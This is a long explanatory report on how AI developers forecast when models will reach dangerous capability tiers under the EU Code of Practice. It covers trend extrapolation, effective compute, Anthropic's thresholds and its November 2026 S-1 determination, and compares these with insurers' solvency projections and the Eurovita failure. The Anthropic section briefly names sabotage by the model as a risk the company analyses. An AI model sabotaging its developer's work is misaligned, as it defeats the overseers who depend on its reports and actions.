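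All figures in this example are invented. A developer's best model has a time horizon of 16 hours (two working days) on hacking exercises, and the next risk tier starts at 160 hours (about a month of full-time work). Reaching that tier requires a tenfold increase, or log₂(160 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.3 doublings. The developer estimates the remaining time by multiplying the number of doublings by the months each one takes.

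The developer now needs a doubling time, and it can calculate three from its own records, depending on which two dates it compares. Its best model could handle half-hour exercises 35 months ago, two-hour exercises 12 months ago and four-hour exercises 6 months ago.

| Period used for the trend | Growth in task length | Time per doubling | Next tier reached in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 6 months | 4 to 16 hours | 3 months | 10 months |
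| Last 12 months | 2 to 16 hours | 4 months | 13 months |
| Last 35 months | 0.5 to 16 hours | 7 months | 23 months |

The same record gives a crossing date 10 to 23 months away, depending on where the developer starts the trend line. The recent period reflects current methods but includes only two or three models, so one unusually good model could account for the whole speed-up. The long period has more data but includes a slow stretch that may be over. To choose between them, the developer has to judge why progress accelerated. If the cause was a training technique that gave a single large gain, the slower rate may return. If AI tools have made its researchers permanently more productive, the faster rate may last or even increase. The developer should include this reasoning in the justification that the Code requires.

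Suppose the developer thinks the doubling time is most likely four months, with a 10% chance that it is three months or less and a 10% chance that it is seven or more. It can then enter 10, 13 and 23 months in METR's form as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. Drawing a straight line between the first two points gives a probability of about one in three of passing the tier within 12 months.

The estimate depends more on the doubling time than on the other inputs. Lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven would add ten months to the central estimate of 13 months. If the developer had set the tier at 320 hours instead of 160, the model would need one more doubling, and the estimate would rise to 17 months. If testers had failed to bring out the model's full ability, and its true time horizon today were 24 hours, the estimate would fall to 11 months.

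The required success rate can change the estimate by more than a year. Wikiwand gives Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 80% reliability as 1 hour and 3 minutes, which is 3.8 doublings below its horizon at 50%. If both horizons doubled every four months, a model would reach a tier requiring 80% reliability about 15 months later than one requiring 50%.

Capability also rises in steps, because new models come at intervals. If the developer trains a major new model every six months, the trend puts the one in month 12 at 128 hours, just below the tier, and the one in month 18 at 362 hours, far above it. The developer would first have a model above the tier in month 18, although the trend line crosses into the tier in month 13. Smaller updates in between could bring that date forward. The developer can allow for this because it knows its training schedule, but an outsider with only the public trend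 can't.

### Computing power and better algorithms

A developer can also forecast from the factors that make models better, which a trend line of past improvement leaves out. Models generally improve when companies train them with more computing power or with better algorithms, which get more out of the same power. Researchers multiply computing power by the efficiency of the algorithms to get a single measure called effective compute. If a company uses three times as much computing power as a year ago, and its algorithms need only a third as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown ninefold.

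To turn this into a date, the developer trains a series of smaller models and measures how their abilities grow with effective compute. Suppose task length doubles with every fourfold increase in effective compute. Going from 16 to 160 hours then takes a hundredfold increase. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, that takes 25 months. If algorithms stopped improving and only computing power kept tripling every year, it would take 50 months.

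The method is useful when the future will differ from the past. A company that has ordered enough chips to train its next model with ten times the computing power can count on a tenfold gain from that run, leaving another tenfold to come from algorithms or later hardware. A trend line would miss that jump, and it would also miss a slowdown if the company couldn't get enough electricity or training data. The Code lists forecasts of algorithmic efficiency, compute use, data availability and energy use among the information a signatory can gather when it analyses a risk, so developers may already have much of the information the method needs.

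The main weakness of this method is that it assumes the pattern in small models continues in large ones. An ability can appear in a new generation with no trace in earlier ones, leaving no pattern to extend. The older METR draft therefore has developers document such abilities when they compare generations. A model can also improve without a new training run, for example through better tools or more computing power for each answer, so a forecast based only on training would put the date too late.

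### Expert judgement and pooled forecasts

For some risks, the developer has no good series of numbers to extend, so it can ask specialists, such as biologists, security researchers and the engineers who train its models. In a structured exercise, each expert first privately gives a probability and the reasons for it, so that the most senior person doesn't sway the others. The experts then compare reasons and revise their probabilities.

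Experts can consider information that trend lines leave out, such as a promising experiment last month or a shortage of good test data. But few people know both how models are improving and how hard it is to make a weapon, and employees may have an incentive to give a date that suits the company's plans. Expert forecasts also add no information if they only repeat a published trend.

Pooling several forecasts reduces the effect of any one person's error. If five forecasters put the chance of passing a tier within a year at 20%, 35%, 40%, 50% and 80%, the average is 45% and the median is 40%. Their errors partly cancel out if they reasoned independently. If all five relied on the same chart of task lengths, any mistake in the chart would affect the average, and their close agreement would make the average look more certain than it was.

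The Code lets a company use estimates produced with other providers, but a joint forecast usually concerns the industry's best model, while a tier estimate concerns the company's own. If the joint forecast puts the first model above a tier 10 months away and the company is usually six months behind the leader, its own estimate should be nearer 16 months. For a company at the front, the joint forecast may be too late, because the other providers know less about the newest models than it does.

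METR's form allows any of these methods, and a developer could use one to check another. In the two invented examples, extrapolating recent trends gave 10 to 13 months, while using effective compute gave 25 months. A gap that large would be a reason to look for a wrong assumption before averaging the two.

### From a test score to real harm

Every method so far predicts a test result, but the tier is supposed to represent a danger. Inferring the danger from the result is the weakest part of the estimate. METR warns developers in the specimen that benchmark scores do not map clearly to the capacity for real-world harm.

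METR's first cyber tier describes a model that can carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own at no greater cost than human experts. To make this measurable, METR replaces it with a 50% success rate on eight-hour hacking exercises. This measure leaves out cost and most of the conditions of a real attack. An exercise normally has a solution that someone has checked, and no security team is watching for intruders.

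The test can therefore overstate the danger. If a real attack required ten steps, and the model had one attempt at each with a 50% chance of success, it would complete the whole attack about once in a thousand tries. The test can also understate the danger. A criminal who can run the model against ten thousand companies doesn't need a high success rate, and a model that can retry a failed step without anyone noticing will usually complete it eventually.

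In the first example, the developer set the tier at 160 hours. Suppose it doesn't know whether real danger begins at 80 hours or at 640. Even if it knew that task length would double every four months, the dangerous model could arrive anywhere from 9 to 21 months from now, a range almost as wide as the one from the three doubling times. The two uncertainties add to each other, and better forecasting of test scores reduces only one of them.

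The link between test scores and risk is even less direct for biological and chemical weapons. METR's tier describes a model that significantly raises the chance that non-experts could make or use a weapon capable of killing more than 100 people. Nobody can test that directly, so METR presumes that a model has reached the tier if it does about as well on biology benchmarks as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The developers of those three models had concluded, as a precaution, that their models might have reached an equivalent tier. Forecasting when another model will match them therefore means forecasting its benchmark scores, and the link from those scores to weapons risk rests on the three developers' precautionary judgments. METR would drop the presumption if better evidence pointed the other way, such as results from an experiment comparing novices' laboratory work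 with and without a model's help.

METR leaves the tier for harmful manipulation undefined and notes that developers should define a measurable one. An earlier draft included a definition, which METR called vague. Without a defined tier, a company has no threshold to extrapolate to, so it could only ask experts when its models will become dangerously persuasive, and each expert might have a different threshold in mind.

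The Code addresses part of this by requiring tests with external validity, meaning that their results are a good enough guide to how a model behaves outside the test. Companies can support this by documenting how the test differs from real conditions. They also commit to using their best efforts to gather information for the tier estimates from models already on the market, such as by looking for traces of them in known malware. If criminals were already using a model with a 16-hour time horizon for serious attacks, the company would have good reason to lower its tier from 160 hours, which would make the forecast crossing date earlier. But this evidence is available only after release, and none exists for a tier that no company's model has reached.

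## What have AI developers said so far about when the next tier will come?

The AI Office receives each signatory's unredacted Framework, so a company whose public summary has no tier estimate may still have given the AI Office one. In July 2025, before any signatory had to write a Framework under the Code, Stelling, Yang and colleagues compared leading companies' practices with a draft of the Code in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*.

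Anthropic has published the most about what it expects from its own future models. It has given an earliest date for one of its capability thresholds, and in November 2026 it announced that it had met that threshold, based on its expectations rather than observations. Anthropic made these statements under its voluntary policy and in a stock market filing, so they are not tier estimates in the Code's sense. They also don't show what OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI or xAI expects, or whether those companies have published their own estimates.

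One developer's forecast dates don't apply to another's tiers, because each developer defines its tiers differently. OpenAI's Tier 3 for biological weapons includes a model that can carry out the whole process without human help. Anthropic's higher threshold for such weapons depends on whether a model can replace a rare kind of specialist.

### The thresholds in Anthropic's policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since 8 July 2026, covers four kinds of dangerous capability. Anthropic's strongest models already have one of them, the ability to help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic analyses another, sabotage by the model, in its Risk Reports. Its statements about the future mostly concern the remaining two, novel weapons and automated research.

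A model reaches the threshold for novel weapons if it can stand in for the experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing such weapons, which could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes that, with the model's help, could do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

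Anthropic would reach its threshold for automated research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if they caused a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which it defines as twice the normal rate. In the company's illustration, effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year, so doubling the rate means fitting two years of growth into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). An 18-fold gain would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate.

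To meet Anthropic's threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the best pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up, and the trend must seem likely to bring even more acceleration if it continues. Anthropic needs only to "observe or expect" the doubling, so a forecast is enough.

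Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July revision, AI tools that only make up for a slowdown do not meet the threshold. Suppose that, without AI, progress would have slowed from a ninefold gain a year to a threefold one, and AI tools keep it at ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, because two years of threefold gains make a ninefold gain, but progress is no faster than before the slowdown. Anthropic added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

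The company also revised the novel weapons threshold in May. Such changes make a company's earlier forecasts harder to check. If a developer predicts in May that it will pass a threshold early the next year, then redefines the threshold in July, anyone checking the prediction has to decide which definition applies.

The policy is also an incomplete basis for forecasting, because Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that its models have passed a threshold. It had already moved away from fixed rules in version 2.0, from October 2024, when it dropped a sixfold buffer from its testing method. Anthropic said the science of testing was not mature enough to predict confidently how large a buffer it needed. Instead, it undertook to give informal estimates of how further scaling would affect its models' performance on the same tests.

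That may be a fair description of the science, but under the Code, tiers should be measurable. A company that used these thresholds in its Framework would have to add tests for them before it could give the AI Office a date that anyone could check.

### "As soon as early 2027"

Anthropic's most specific date is in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals that the policy has required since version 3.0. In the edition of 19 October 2026, Anthropic considers it "plausible, as soon as early 2027" that models will fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. Anthropic used the same words in the May edition.

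The statement includes a time and a capability but falls well short of a tier estimate. "As soon as" gives the earliest date Anthropic thinks plausible, without a central estimate or a latest date, and "plausible" could mean a 5% chance or a 40% chance. On METR's form, two developers with the same public wording might both enter early 2027 as their 10th percentile, but one might enter 2029 as its 50th and the other the middle of 2027. The roadmap also contains no reasoning for the date. Anthropic redacts parts of the public version and shares the full one with its full-time employees, its board and the trust that helps govern the company.

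The roadmap is even vaguer about novel weapons. Under the heading "Potential advances in the next few months", Anthropic writes that it is monitoring for models that could significantly help well-supported teams of experts, and describes the protections it will apply "if and when" it finds one. The heading suggests that the capability may be close, but the text under it contains no prediction that it will arrive.

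Even the starting point of the few months is unclear. Anthropic gave the date 22 February 2026 for the passage before the forecast, which covers the capabilities of its current models, and left both passages unchanged in May and October. The few months were over by October if they began in February, but run into 2027 if they began in October.

The two documents also no longer describe the same capability. The October roadmap gives a rough time for a capability involving weapons that would cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19, while the policy's threshold requires only comparable damage. A model could therefore pass the policy's threshold without reaching the capability in the roadmap.

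Anthropic's other public statements concern broader ideas of powerful AI. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a November 2025 post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, examines the company's prediction of systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held something like this view. The post calls such systems plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

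Anthropic was less definite in June 2026. *When AI builds itself* includes a timeline of the company's own development that ends with models that build and train their successors, a stage dated "20XX?". Anthropic wrote that this was not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. A reader can't score that statement, because it has no date and no measure of what institutions are prepared for.

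The early 2027 date has practical consequences, because Anthropic planned its safeguards around it. The company expected to have accomplished most of its roadmap goals by the time its models could automate research on this scale. It reported on them on 19 October:

| Goal | State on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Experimental projects for extreme security | Broadly achieved, without matching physical security controls |
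| Automated search for weaknesses in safeguards against misuse | Completed ahead of the target of 1 January 2027 |
| Proposals for policymakers | Achieved in July; two new ones due in December and January |
| Automated investigation of attacks | Target 1 January 2027 |
| Central records of critical development work, with AI monitoring | Target 1 January 2027 |
| Checks that Claude follows Anthropic's published principles | Goal retired in its current form |

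Another goal, a broad programme of security improvements, has a target of 1 July 2027. These are target dates for safeguards, and Anthropic calls its roadmap goals ambitious but achievable, not hard commitments. A forecasting error would still matter, because the monitoring and the attack investigations might not be ready if the capability arrived six months before the company expected it.

### The Risk Reports of February and August 2026

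Anthropic's Risk Reports contain much more analysis than the roadmap, though little of it is about the future. Under the current policy, each report covers Anthropic's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. This must include unreleased models, at least those that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

In the February report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the argument applied to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, but the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Even a well-supported argument would not cover the next, more capable model. It would show that a company considers itself below a threshold today, but a forecaster also needs to know how far below the company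 is and how fast it is approaching the threshold.

The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, supplied some of that information. Its main subjects include Claude Mythos 5 and a model called only "Model 2". In the part on automated research, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators, measures that tend to change before the results do, pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company was fairly confident the speed-up in 2025 had causes other than AI, but believed its own models had been a key factor in keeping the faster trend going until July.

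A company reporting "less than a factor of 2" could be at 1.2, probably some way from the threshold, or at 1.99, almost there. Zinner reports METR's calculation that the figures in the unredacted version imply a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's illustration, that would correspond to a 76-fold gain in a year instead of the required 81-fold. The public wording was accurate but left out how small the margin was, which readers would need to know to estimate when Anthropic would cross the threshold.

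### Meeting a threshold by expectation

Anthropic announced its decision on the threshold in its S-1, the registration document that a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public. It changed the wording twice within about two weeks, as Zinner traces:

- **26 October 2026.** Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened.
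- **2 November.** It added that it had in the past failed to identify an acceleration until afterwards, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- **10 November.** It stated that it had determined that it had met the threshold. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

According to the filing of 10 November, Anthropic based the determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", which it contrasted with what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in the system card (the safety document published with a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had written that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

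Zinner points out that the two documents don't contradict each other. The system card is about one model, and the filing is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. Under the policy's "observe or expect" rule, the company can meet the threshold without having any model that does so on its own.

Anthropic has a good reason to accept expectations as evidence. Benchmark results show faster progress only after the company has done the research that produced it. If Anthropic waited for several models to confirm the new trend, it would strengthen its safeguards after the acceleration they were meant to address.

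But the rule also allows two possible dates for crossing the threshold. Suppose a developer's progress is running at 1.6 times the normal rate in November, and it confidently expects to reach 2.0 the following June. It meets the threshold in November under the "expect" part of the rule, but in June at the earliest under the "observe" part, and probably later, because it needs results to measure the pace. A forecast of the crossing date could be exactly right or seven months off, depending on which date counts.

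Anthropic's forecast of early 2027 has this problem. Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November 2026, before the earliest date it had called plausible, so the forecast looks slightly too late. But if the models it expects in early 2027 double the pace, the forecast will have been about right. If they don't, the declaration will have been a false alarm.

The filing doesn't provide the facts needed to tell these cases apart. Zinner notes that Anthropic doesn't say which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. The company has more detailed forecasts. Zinner reports that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from discussing some of the evidence in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), including forecasts of metrics for future models. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information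 that could accelerate other AI developers.

A stock market filing is also an unusual place for a safety forecast. Companies tend to err on the side of listing risks in a prospectus because investors can sue over omitted ones, which gives Anthropic a reason to declare the threshold met early. But declaring it met also draws attention to unfinished safeguards and may alarm regulators, which is a reason to wait. METR's reviews suggest that the call was close whatever the incentives. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

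The determination could also affect how closely outsiders can examine the next forecast. Under the policy, Anthropic must obtain a full external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and contains redactions serious enough that readers cannot judge its conclusions. A "highly capable" model is one the company concludes has crossed the automated research threshold. Anthropic has now declared that it has met the threshold, but it has not named a model that crosses it. On a strict reading, a report covering only Mythos 5.2 and weaker models would therefore not require the review. The company has obtained outside reviews before, and it says it is evaluating the implications of the determination and will publish further reports.

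To turn the filing into a tier estimate, the AI Office would need information from Anthropic that the filing lacks. It would need a test that a particular model can pass or fail, because the Code's estimate concerns having a model above a tier, whereas the company's overall pace can meet this threshold. It would also need a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the reasons for it. Anthropic may already have supplied all of this in its Framework.

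### A proposal to pool forecasts

The AI Office can read all the estimates but can't easily combine them, because companies may define their tiers differently. If one company defines its next cyber tier by 40-hour hacking exercises and another by 160-hour ones, estimates of 8 and 16 months could reflect the same view of progress.

At its meeting on 27 March 2026, the Signatory Taskforce, where the AI Office and the signatories discuss how to apply the Code, considered a proposal for a shared approach to forecasting. Signatories would answer forecasting questions twice a year, and their answers would circulate only in anonymised and aggregated form. Signatories raised objections.

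The Taskforce met again on 17 July. CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* says the safety discussion covered how companies can learn from the use of their models after release, and clauses that let a developer go further because a competitor has released an unsafe system. It says the AI Office wants companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances. The summary does not mention pooled forecasts.

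If everyone answered the same question, such as when any company will first have a model that succeeds at half of a given set of 160-hour exercises, the AI Office could compare the results from one round to the next. A smaller developer without its own forecasting team would also gain a reference point.

Anonymity would be hard to guarantee, because only a few companies build the most advanced models. Suppose four of them answer and the published average is 14 months. A company that had answered 8 months could work out that the other three averaged 16, and infer that it was probably ahead. Publishing a median or a broad range would reveal less. Anthropic redacted its own forecasts from METR's assessment, which shows that at least one leading developer considers such forecasts valuable to competitors.

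Aggregation would also limit what the AI Office could learn about each company. Two rounds a year on the Code's four compulsory risks would produce eight pooled forecasts annually, which would build a track record faster than waiting for each company to cross its own tiers. But that record would cover only the group's forecasts. If the pooled date for a cyber tier turned out to be a year too late, the AI Office could not tell from the aggregate whether every company had been wrong or one had been right and the others had outweighed it.

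## How accurate have insurers' projections been?

Insurers have been doing ORSAs under Solvency II since 2016, so national supervisors could by now compare many of the projections with what happened. Outsiders can't, because insurers send the ORSA report only to the supervisor. Insurers also publish a yearly report on their solvency, but under the expectations in EIOPA's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA)* (2018), it can describe how the insurer carries out the ORSA without giving the result.

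No public dataset therefore shows projected solvency ratios next to actual ones, so an outsider can't tell whether a typical three-year projection misses by 5 points or 30. The indirect evidence comes from supervisors' reviews of ORSA reports, the shocks of 2020 and 2022, the collapse of an Italian insurer, and UK comparisons of planned and actual profits. It shows the direction and causes of insurers' errors better than their size.

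### Supervisors' reviews of ORSA reports

EIOPA (2017) based its first conclusions about ORSAs on national supervisors' assessments. Most insurers had made good progress, but they relied too heavily on the standard formula, needed better stress scenarios and did not assess every potential risk. In *Learning lessons from Solvency II*, Bernardino, then EIOPA's chairman, added that many insurers had not linked the ORSA to their business model or to the actions managers would take.

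Relying on the formula affects accuracy because any risk it leaves out, such as the government bond risk in the earlier example, is missing from every year of the projection.

The German supervisor, BaFin, found a more basic problem. According to its *ORSA Reports* (2017), many insurers did the assessment in the third or fourth quarter but used data from the previous year's accounts. Suppose the example insurer, with own funds of €600 million and an SCR of €400 million, holds €400 million in shares and starts its projection in October from last December's figures. If share prices have since fallen by 10%, its ratio is now about 140%, but the projection still starts at 150%.

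Many of the German reports also gave projected figures for own funds and the SCR without the assumptions behind them. If a ratio later came out at 120% instead of the projected 150%, BaFin could not have told from the report whether the markets or the insurer's sales plan had caused the difference.

The Isle of Man Financial Services Authority's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Thematic Report and Feedback* (2024) reports 93 non-life insurers' answers to a questionnaire. All 93 expected to meet their capital requirements throughout the projection if their plans worked out. Every insurer that had to compare its own risks with the standard formula's assumptions found no material difference, and 29% ran no reverse stress test.

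The 93 positive answers can't all be relied on as forecasts, though they are not suspicious in themselves for a base case. If each of the 93 insurers had an independent 1% chance of falling short in a given year, the chance that at least one would fall short would be about 61%.

The most recent EU-wide review concerns climate change only. EIOPA's *Public statement on the monitoring exercise on the use of climate change* (2025) reports significant progress but also important remaining challenges, including the consistency and comparability of the analyses. The climate scenarios run for decades, so nobody can compare them with outcomes yet.

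All these reviewers judged insurers' methods. Their findings can't establish how large the errors were, because the quality of a method doesn't determine how accurate its projections turn out to be. For example, a careless projection can be right if markets stay calm. The reviewers did identify risks and combinations of risks that insurers tended to leave out, and some of these occurred in the next two shocks.

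### The pandemic

In early 2020, the pandemic caused share prices to fall, reducing the value of insurers' investments, while customers claimed for cancelled events, abandoned trips and closed businesses. EIOPA's *Supervisory Statement on ORSA in the Context of COVID-19* (2021) also listed claims from higher mortality and sickness, and lawsuits over what policies covered.

BaFin's *How insurers can get stress tests right* (August 2020) is the best clue to whether insurers had tested for such a combination. It followed spot checks of insurers' reports, many of which were probably written before the pandemic. Insurers very often stressed one factor at a time, such as share prices or interest rates, and rarely combined market risks with underwriting risks. They only occasionally included reverse stress tests. Many tests had no material effect on the results, which can mean either that the insurer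 was robust or that it chose a mild test.

Testing one factor at a time can hide a serious weakness. The example insurer expects own funds of €620 million and an SCR of €420 million after a year, and its board wants a ratio of at least 125% after a severe stress. For simplicity, the SCR stays the same in each test:

| Test | Loss | Solvency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices fall by 20% | 80 | 128.6% |
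| Claims jump | 60 | 133.3% |
| Both in the same year | 140 | 114.3% |

The insurer passes each single-shock test but fails the combined one. An ORSA with only the first two rows would have been correct about each shock but left the board unprepared for 2020.

By July 2021, EIOPA expected most insurers to have included a pandemic scenario in their ORSAs, according to its *Supervisory statement on the ORSA in the context of COVID-19* (2021). This was more than a year after the shock, so it doesn't show how many insurers had such a scenario beforehand. EIOPA wanted exposed insurers to test several degrees of severity, over at least three years in most cases, and to recalculate own funds and the SCR for each. It also asked them to consider how policyholders might react, for example by cancelling their policies.

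### The rise in interest rates

Soon afterwards, policyholders' reactions became the main problem for Italian life insurers. From 2022, the European Central Bank raised interest rates quickly to fight inflation. Higher rates reduce the market value of an insurer's bonds, but also the present value of what it owes. In Italy, life insurers' obligations fell in value more than their assets, and their solvency ratios rose, according to the IMF's *Technical Note on Selected Issues in Insurance Supervision and Regulation* (2026). An insurer that had assumed unchanged rates in its projection would have been too pessimistic on this point.

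But higher rates also gave customers a reason to surrender their policies, meaning cash them in early, and reinvest the money at a better return. Surrenders peaked at around 90% of premiums across the Italian life sector. Among life insurers that sell through banks and financial advisers, they reached 119% at the end of March 2023, according to the Bank of Italy, as reported by the news site Kitco (2023). At that level, an insurer pays departing customers €119 for every €100 it collects in premiums, before paying any other claims.

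Surrenders can reverse the gain that a life insurer makes when interest rates rise. A hypothetical insurer has assets of €1,000 million and technical provisions of €850 million, so its own funds are €150 million. If interest rates rise by two percentage points, its assets lose 12%, or €120 million, and its obligations, which run for longer, fall by 16%, or €136 million. Before any surrenders, its own funds rise to €166 million.

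Some Italian insurers did not penalise customers for leaving early, so suppose customers can still withdraw the old value of their policies. If 20% leave, the insurer pays €170 million to settle obligations it now values at €143 million, a loss of €27 million. Its own funds drop to €139 million, which is less than it had before rates rose. The gain from higher rates is wiped out once about 12% of customers have left.

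In March 2023, the Italian insurance supervisor IVASS picked 18 life insurers that looked especially vulnerable. It had them recalculate their own funds and SCR for interest rate rises of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 percentage points, for lapse rates of 15% and 20%, and for both shocks together. It then required 10 insurers and one group to strengthen their capital and revise their risk limits, so that their own funds would not later fall below the SCR.

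These 18 insurers' own assessments had apparently not led them to hold enough capital for rising rates and departing customers. IVASS had chosen them for their weaknesses, so the result doesn't describe the whole market.

### Eurovita

One Italian life insurer did fail. Eurovita was a mid-sized company that the British private equity firm Cinven had assembled from several insurers, starting in 2016, with the aim of selling it within five years. The IMF's history of the case allows a rare comparison of solvency targets with outcomes:

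| Date | Target or required ratio | Actual ratio |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | 200% | 200%, as Eurovita reported it |
| End of 2019 | 150% | Below 150% |
| 2020 | 150% | Below 125% |
| End of 2021 | 150% | 136% as reported, 116% after correction |
| September 2022 | 200% | Below 100% |

Eurovita missed its 2019 target well before interest rates rose, even though it had borrowed €65 million that June in a form that counts as own funds. It had also paid a large dividend in 2018 without giving IVASS the required notice.

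During an inspection that ended in February 2022, Eurovita corrected its methods for valuing its obligations and calculating its SCR. The corrections cut its 2021 solvency ratio from 136% to 116%, removing more than half of its margin above the legal minimum of 100%. Any projection that started from 136% therefore started 20 points too high.

Inspectors also found shortcomings in Eurovita's assessment of its current and prospective solvency risk. Battista quotes this finding in *Od egzekucji do rozwiązania*, an article on the insurer's failure. It is the closest thing in the public record to an official judgment on the accuracy of a real insurer's ORSA, but it includes no projected figures.

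IVASS extended EIOPA's 2021 stress test of European insurers to include Eurovita, whose solvency ratio after the stress was 9%, the lowest of all participants. Eurovita argued that the test was too severe and took no corrective action.

EIOPA had built that test around a prolonged pandemic with low interest rates, so its scenario did not match the events of 2022. The test still showed how little loss Eurovita could absorb. A stress test can reveal that an insurer is fragile even if the scenario is unlikely and never happens.

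The rescue measures also failed. In September 2022, Eurovita calculated that it needed €642 million to reach a ratio of 200%. Cinven did not provide it, no outside investor was interested, and Eurovita fell below its SCR by the end of the month. IVASS rejected its recovery plan in January 2023 because it had no realistic basis. Cinven contributed €100 million in February. A projection that counted on the owner to restore the ratio to 200% that September would have been wrong by the full €642 million.

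The problems also reinforced one another. Kitco, citing the Bank of Italy, reported that higher rates reduced the value of Eurovita's bonds and encouraged customers to leave, and that Cinven's refusal to put in more money made them leave faster. Paying out departing customers would have forced Eurovita to sell investments at a loss, lowering its solvency ratio further. IVASS suspended surrenders from 6 February 2023 until the end of October. A group of insurers and banks then took over the business, and no policyholder lost money.

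To anticipate this, Eurovita would have needed a scenario in which rates rose, customers left and its owner refused to help, all within about a year. Battista says Eurovita matched its assets to its obligations extremely poorly. He adds that after a fundamental change, customers can behave very differently than models built on past data suggest.

Eurovita is a single case, well documented only because it failed. Most Italian insurers came through the same period with higher solvency ratios, so its errors can't be used to estimate those of the sector. They do show how far a projection can go wrong when the starting figures, the scenarios and the planned management actions are all unreliable.

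The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the EU-wide stress test in July 2011, but governments had to rescue it that October after it lost access to short-term funding. The test measured whether banks had enough capital, and Dexia's immediate problem was cash. An insurer's solvency ratio is likewise a poor guide to how many customers will ask for their money back in a given month. The comparison has limits, because a bank's short-term lenders can leave within days, whereas life insurance customers often face penalties or lose tax advantages if they cash in their policies early.

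### Planned and actual profits

Listed insurers often publish targets for their solvency ratio or for the capital they expect to generate over several years, and anyone can compare these with later solvency reports. Meeting a target ratio is limited evidence of accurate forecasting, because the insurer can act to reach it, for example by cutting its dividend. The example insurer planned a profit of €50 million and a dividend of €30 million. If it earns only €30 million and cuts the dividend to €10 million, its own funds still reach €620 million as planned, although its profit is 40% below plan. Capital generated before dividends is a better test, since cutting the dividend doesn't change it.

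The most direct comparison of plans with results comes from Lloyd's of London, a market in which groups of investors called syndicates insure specialised risks such as ships and satellites. Lloyd's compared the profits forecast in syndicates' business plans with the profits they achieved and found striking evidence of over-optimism, according to Insurance Insider's *Lloyd’s says syndicate business plans ‘overly optimistic’*. The finding concerns profits, which are only one input to a capital projection, and specialised risks are harder to predict than ordinary motor or home insurance.

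The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has found the same tendency for years, including in capital calculations. Its 2018 *Market conditions facing specialist general insurers* warned that some firms took credit for improving a portfolio before results justified it. Some also seemed optimistic about future profits when calculating their regulatory solvency, and so might have understated the capital they needed.

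The PRA returned to the subject in December 2023 with a review of internal models, which insurers use to calculate their SCR with the supervisor's approval. According to the PRA's *Underwriting profit allowed for in internal models for general insurance*, some firms copied profits from their business plans into the model. At some firms, the risk managers had noticed the optimism, but the PRA found little evidence that those checking the model had taken it into account.

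Too much optimism distorts the solvency ratio in two ways. Suppose an insurer's yearly result follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of €100 million. A 1-in-200 bad year is then about €258 million worse than the average year. If the insurer expects an average profit of €30 million, its model gives an SCR of €228 million. If a realistic average is €10 million, the SCR should be €248 million.

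The insurer has own funds of €400 million today and projects €430 million and a solvency ratio of 189% in a year. The realistic projection is €410 million and 165%. Overestimating expected profit by €20 million has raised projected own funds and lowered the projected SCR, which together raise the projected ratio by 24 points.

The PRA was still concerned about insurers' profit assumptions in 2026. *Dear CEO PRA letter priorities are well judged as market conditions soften* (2026), by the consultancy LCP, reports that the regulator's annual letter to insurers repeated a message from the year before: the PRA may take further action where insurers with internal models assume overly optimistic profits. LCP says the PRA will also talk to the firms with the biggest differences between actual and assumed profitability. Falling insurance prices make the issue more pressing, because a plan that carries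 last year's profit margins forward will overstate profits.

### Why some errors are small and others large

The example insurer expected a ratio of 147.6% after one year and 142.5% after three. Its projection reacts very differently to different mistakes:

| What turns out differently | Effect on the solvency ratio |
|---|---|
| Claims of €300 million are 2% above plan in year 3 | 1 point lower in year 3 |
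| The SCR grows by 7% a year instead of 5% | 8 points lower in year 3 |
| Profit is €30 million a year instead of €50 million | 13 points lower in year 3 |
| Shares fall by 25% and corporate bonds lose value | 38 points lower in year 1 |

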